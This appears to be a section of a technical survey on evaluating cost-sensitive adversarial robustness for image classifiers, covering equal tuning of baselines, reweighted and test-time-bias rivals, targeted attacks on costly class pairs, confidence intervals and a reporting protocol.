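A cost-sensitive network can beat a uniform one on a chosen pair because of its cost matrix, but also because it was tuned more, the uniform network was weak, the attack never targeted the costly class, or chance differences on a few test images favoured it. A fair comparison rules out these other causes, and no published comparison rules out all of them.

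### Giving the uniform loss the same tuning

On MNIST, Zhang and Evans compared networks by their error on the costly pairs. They also used this error to choose each cost-sensitive network from 11 settings of $\alpha$. The uniform network had only one setting, and they picked its best epoch by overall robust error instead.

A fairer rival uses their own loss with every cost set to 1:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq j}e^{-J_k(x_i)}\Big)$$

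The tester then tunes $\alpha$ for each task by the same rules as for the cost-sensitive network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the second term is $10\alpha$ times the average robust loss, and the two terms have equal weight at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ grows, Wong and Kolter's uniform loss outweighs the clean term, so the published baseline is in effect this uniform defence with $\alpha$ set to infinity.

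Zhang and Evans found that a smaller $\alpha$ lowers clean error and raises robust error with the cost-sensitive loss. If the same holds for equal costs, tuning would mainly narrow the gap in clean error, which was 31.8% for the uniform CIFAR-10 network and between 24.8% and 31.6% for the cost-sensitive ones. Robust error might also fall a little, since an image the network already mistakes for the target has no guarantee. Tuning is unlikely to explain the drop from 19.9% to 1.2% for frogs taken for birds, but it could explain more of the drop from 12.1% to 8.0% for vehicles taken for animals.

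Because most methods can trade clean accuracy for robustness, a tester should also compare them at equal clean accuracy. When Xin and colleagues reran Zhang and Evans's older method for a single pair, its clean accuracy was 61.2%, about 20 points lower than that of Margin-CS. In another task, the cost was 10 for mistaking a cat for a dog and 1 for mistaking it for a bird or a deer. There the older method had 78.0% clean accuracy and a robust cost of 2.78, compared with 79.5% and 2.39 for Margin-CS. Much of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the setting chosen for the older method.

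Tuning was also uneven within the smoothing experiments. Xin and colleagues left the main setting of MACER, the uniform defence they compared against, at its default, but for Margin-CS they tried six settings of the loss weights and 16 combinations of the radius limits.

One task in *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, shows how to control a comparison. It fixes the data, architectures, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks, and lets only the training attack and loss vary. A cost-sensitive version would need the same restrictions and a score for the costly pairs of classes.

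### Picking the strongest reweighted rival

The reweighted methods of Xin and colleagues are the best baselines in this literature, but which of them is strongest depends on the task. In the ImageNet test, reweighted SmoothAdv trailed Margin-CS by 20 points on the two kinds of lizard. The simpler method of training on noisy images with a larger weight for lizards certified 53%, eight images out of 100 fewer than Margin-CS. For street signs, this simpler method certified 78%, three images out of 50 fewer than Margin-CS. Margin-CS had higher clean accuracy in both cases, by 5.6 points on ImageNet and 1 point on street signs.

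### Subtracting a bias at test time

The cheapest rival needs no retraining. The defender takes a uniformly trained network and subtracts a fixed amount $b$ from the logit of the costly target $t$ before picking the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\,\big(z_k - b\,\mathbf{1}\{k=t\}\big)$$

For an image of any other class, this raises the bound $J_t$ on the true class's lead over $t$ by $b$. Suppose five images of a 4 have bounds of 1.5, 0.4, −0.3, −0.8 and −2.1 against being taken for a 9. The three with negative bounds have no guarantee. With $b = 1$, only the last lacks one, but the network now misses every 9 whose lead over the next class was less than 1.

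If only one seed class $s$ is costly, a narrower rule does less damage. The system outputs $t$ only if its logit exceeds that of $s$ by more than $b$, and otherwise outputs the remaining class with the highest logit. An image of $s$ is then safe from being classified as $t$ whenever $J_t \ge -b$, and images of $t$ that look nothing like $s$ keep their label.

In the earlier one-dimensional example with two bell curves, cost-sensitive training cannot do better than adversarial training with equal costs followed by an adjustment to the scores. Under an attack that shifts inputs by 0.5, adversarial training with equal costs makes B's score exceed A's by $3x$ for an input $x$. Subtracting $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, from B's score moves the threshold from 0 to 0.77, exactly where training with a cost ratio of 10 puts it.

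A deep network can also learn new features that separate the two classes better, which a bias cannot do. The contribution of cost-sensitive training is its improvement over the best bias.

The bias also works with randomized smoothing, whose proof holds for any base network. The defender applies the bias to the base network's logits before each vote and certifies as usual. In either case, the tester has to fit $b$ to the robust network itself, using validation images. Terzi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are much less confident than ordinary ones, so a bias or threshold that suits one will not suit the other.

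Nobody seems to have published this comparison for class pairs. Xin and colleagues list adjusted decision thresholds among the standard tools of cost-sensitive learning, but of these tools they test only reweighting. The closest work is by Hartnett and colleagues, who predict the class with the lowest expected cost, and Pfrommer and colleagues, who use matched thresholds for two classes.

The test could well change some conclusions. With Margin-CS, the model misclassified fewer cats, and it misclassified more dogs as cats but fewer as any other class. Adding a bias to the cat logit would have all three effects, because it would shift predictions from every other class to cat. A bias would not as easily explain the slight rise in overall clean accuracy.

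| Study | Uniform defence on the same network | Tuned for the task | Reweighted rival | Test-time bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Evans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues | No figures | No | No | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Yes | MACER at its default | Yes | No |

### How strong are current uniform models?

Holding the network fixed shows what the cost matrix adds, but a defender choosing a system also needs to know how it compares with the best uniform model available. The usual reference is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models tested with AutoAttack. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024, so the leaders in 2025 and 2026 were 2024 models. All four use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of a network that is already robust.

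| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The second row has the same norm and budget as Xin and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment. In that experiment, Margin-CS certified 92.4% of cats against being taken for dogs, with 67.3% clean accuracy. The uniform leader resists AutoAttack on 87.28% of all images, with any wrong class counting as a failure, and its clean accuracy is 28 points higher. Its robustness was tested with attacks, not proved, and cats are usually harder than the average class. Still, a defender who doesn't need a proof would have little reason to prefer the cost-sensitive network unless a targeted test showed that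 the uniform leader was weak at resisting attacks that turn cats into dogs.

The $\ell_\infty$ leader must be at least as robust at Zhang and Evans's smaller budget of 2/255 as at 8/255, so its error under attack at 2/255, averaged over classes, lies between 6.4%, its clean error, and 24.7%, its error at 8/255. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), trained with a one-step attack at 2/255, had an error of 23.9% under AutoAttack and a clean error of 11%. Zhang and Evans's network for protecting dogs left 28.9% of dog images without a guarantee, and their network for protecting trucks left 15.4% of truck images without one. Both had clean errors of about 31%.

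Among certified networks, the small cost-sensitive ones compare better with uniform defences. AD-CERT, the uniform method described earlier, has a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255, so its certified error averages 34.9% across classes. Zhang and Evans's much older network had a lower error than that on dogs, one of the harder classes, even though AD-CERT had the advantage of a slower, more exact verifier. Running that verifier on the older network would show how much of its remaining error comes only from a loose bound.

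A strong uniform model is more likely to be enough for dissimilar classes, such as cats and airplanes, than for similar ones. Jin and colleagues' large network had an average robust accuracy of 63.3% but only 35.1% on its worst class, so a model's single score on the RobustBench leaderboard can't show how well it protects a chosen pair. RobustBench also offers more than 80 models that a tester can load with a line of code, so running a targeted attack on one pair would take little work.

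### Attacking every costly class

The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 score is for untargeted attacks. For a pair $(j,k)$, an untargeted test gives only limits:

$$\text{share of } j \text{ that ended as } k \;\le\; \text{share that an attacker can turn into } k \;\le\; \text{share misclassified as anything}$$

In the earlier example of 100 cats, where the untargeted attack turned 60 into dogs and none into frogs, the limits for frogs are 0% and 60%, and the true figure is 40%. The upper limit assumes that the attack missed no vulnerable cats. A tester who reports the lower limit as the pair's error gives the most optimistic figure possible.

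AutoAttack doesn't solve this. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes two of its four attacks as targeted, but they aim at particular classes only to find any mistake, and AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. On ImageNet, each targeted attack in the standard version tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes, which may not include the costly one.

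A proper test attacks each image of a costly seed class once for every costly target $k$, and looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\Big[z_k(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne k}z_i(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The attack succeeds if the value is positive. Comparing $k$ with only the true class would not be enough, because a third class could have the highest logit. If the system uses a test-time bias, the attack has to use the logits after the bias is subtracted. With 1,000 seed images and nine targets, the test takes 9,000 runs for each random start, which is far less computation than adversarial training.

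The comparison also needs a strong attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one network with a uniform defence was 51.3% accurate at 8/255 under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% accurate under AutoAttack. This nine-point gap is larger than many of the gains that papers report. The usual advice is to use several different attacks, check that each has converged, and adapt at least one to the defence. This advice matters here because a cost-sensitive loss may obfuscate the gradient towards the classes it protects.

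An attacker who knows the costs will also adapt by switching to the next-best target. In the earlier ransomware example, the attacker could pass off 15 of 100 files only as adware (cost 4), five only as legitimate (cost 10) and 20 as either. Suppose a defence completely blocks the "legitimate" label.

| | Ransomware passed off as legitimate | Average cost of the worst open target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 25% | (25×10 + 15×4)/100 = 3.1 |
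| After it | 0% | (35×4)/100 = 1.4 |
| After it, if 20 safe files become open to adware | 0% | (55×4)/100 = 2.2 |

With both defences, the error for the protected pair falls to zero, but the harm the attacker can still do falls by 55% with one and by 29% with the other. A study that attacks only the protected pair cannot show this difference.

### How much can a few images show?

Twelve of Zhang and Evans's 1,000 frog images had no guarantee against being taken for birds after cost-sensitive training, an error of 1.2%. Another 1,000 frogs would give a somewhat different number. For an observed share $p$ of $n$ images, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true error:

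$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 \text{ for } 95\%$$

The simpler formula $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ works badly for rare errors. For three failures in 980 images, its lower limit is negative.

| Images without a guarantee | Uniform or reweighted rival | 95% interval | Cost-sensitive network | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
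| Frog taken for bird | 199 of 1,000 | 17.5–22.5% | 12 of 1,000 | 0.7–2.1% |
| 0 taken for 2 | 9 of 980 | 0.5–1.7% | 3 of 980 | 0.1–0.9% |
| Street sign taken for anything else | 11 of 50 | 13–35% | 8 of 50 | 8–29% |

The frog result is beyond doubt as far as the choice of images goes. The other two could be luck.

When both networks are tested on the same images, a paired test makes better use of the data. It counts only the images on which exactly one network fails. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks this way. The first attack succeeded on 455 test points where the second failed, and the reverse happened on 263. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance ($p = 7\times10^{-13}$).

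For 0 misclassified as 2, $p$ depends on how much the two sets of failures overlap. If the three remaining failures are among the original nine, the split is six to none and $p$ is 0.03. If they are three different images, the split is nine to three and $p$ is 0.15. Zhang and Evans don't report the overlap, so readers can't calculate $p$.

Confirming a very low error rate takes many images. If none of $n$ images fails, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 seed images with no failures, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 per class.

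These intervals account for the random choice of test images but not for variation between training runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a fast training method lost its robustness in about half of all runs. With a safeguard added, four runs had a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Those figures are for all 10,000 test images, and accuracy on a single pair of classes probably varies more from run to run.

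Choosing pairs after seeing their test errors biases the comparison. Suppose all 90 pairs had a true error of 5% and each was measured on 1,000 images. The ten with the highest measured errors would average about 6.2% by chance. On fresh images, the same network would average 5% on those ten pairs, an apparent improvement of almost a fifth without any new training.

Zhang and Evans used the uniform network's errors on the test set to choose their single pairs and, apparently, their ten most vulnerable pairs. This probably had little effect on their results, because the true errors of digit pairs differ widely and most of the gains were large. Xin and colleagues say they selected their single seed class at random, but also that they report on classes with high error in an ordinary network. Both studies could have chosen pairs just as well using validation images.

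### A reporting protocol

1. Fix the cost matrix, norm and budget before testing. Choose pairs by their harm or by validation errors.
2. On one architecture and dataset, train the cost-sensitive method, the same loss with equal costs, and at least two reweighted methods. Try equally many settings of each, and select them all by the costly pairs' validation error at a stated clean accuracy.
3. Add the equal-cost network with a tuned test-time bias, the strongest public uniform model, and an undefended network of the same architecture. Bunzel recommends the last of these for every robustness paper.
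4. Attack every costly target separately, and state the number of steps and restarts. For certified results, use the same verifier on every network.
5. Report clean accuracy overall and for each costly seed and target class, the error of each costly pair and its reverse, the average cost of the worst open target, and overall robust accuracy.
6. Give counts of images with 95% intervals, the number of images on which only one of two networks fails, and the results of at least three training runs.
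7. Publish the full table of targeted results as numbers, so that others can apply their own costs.
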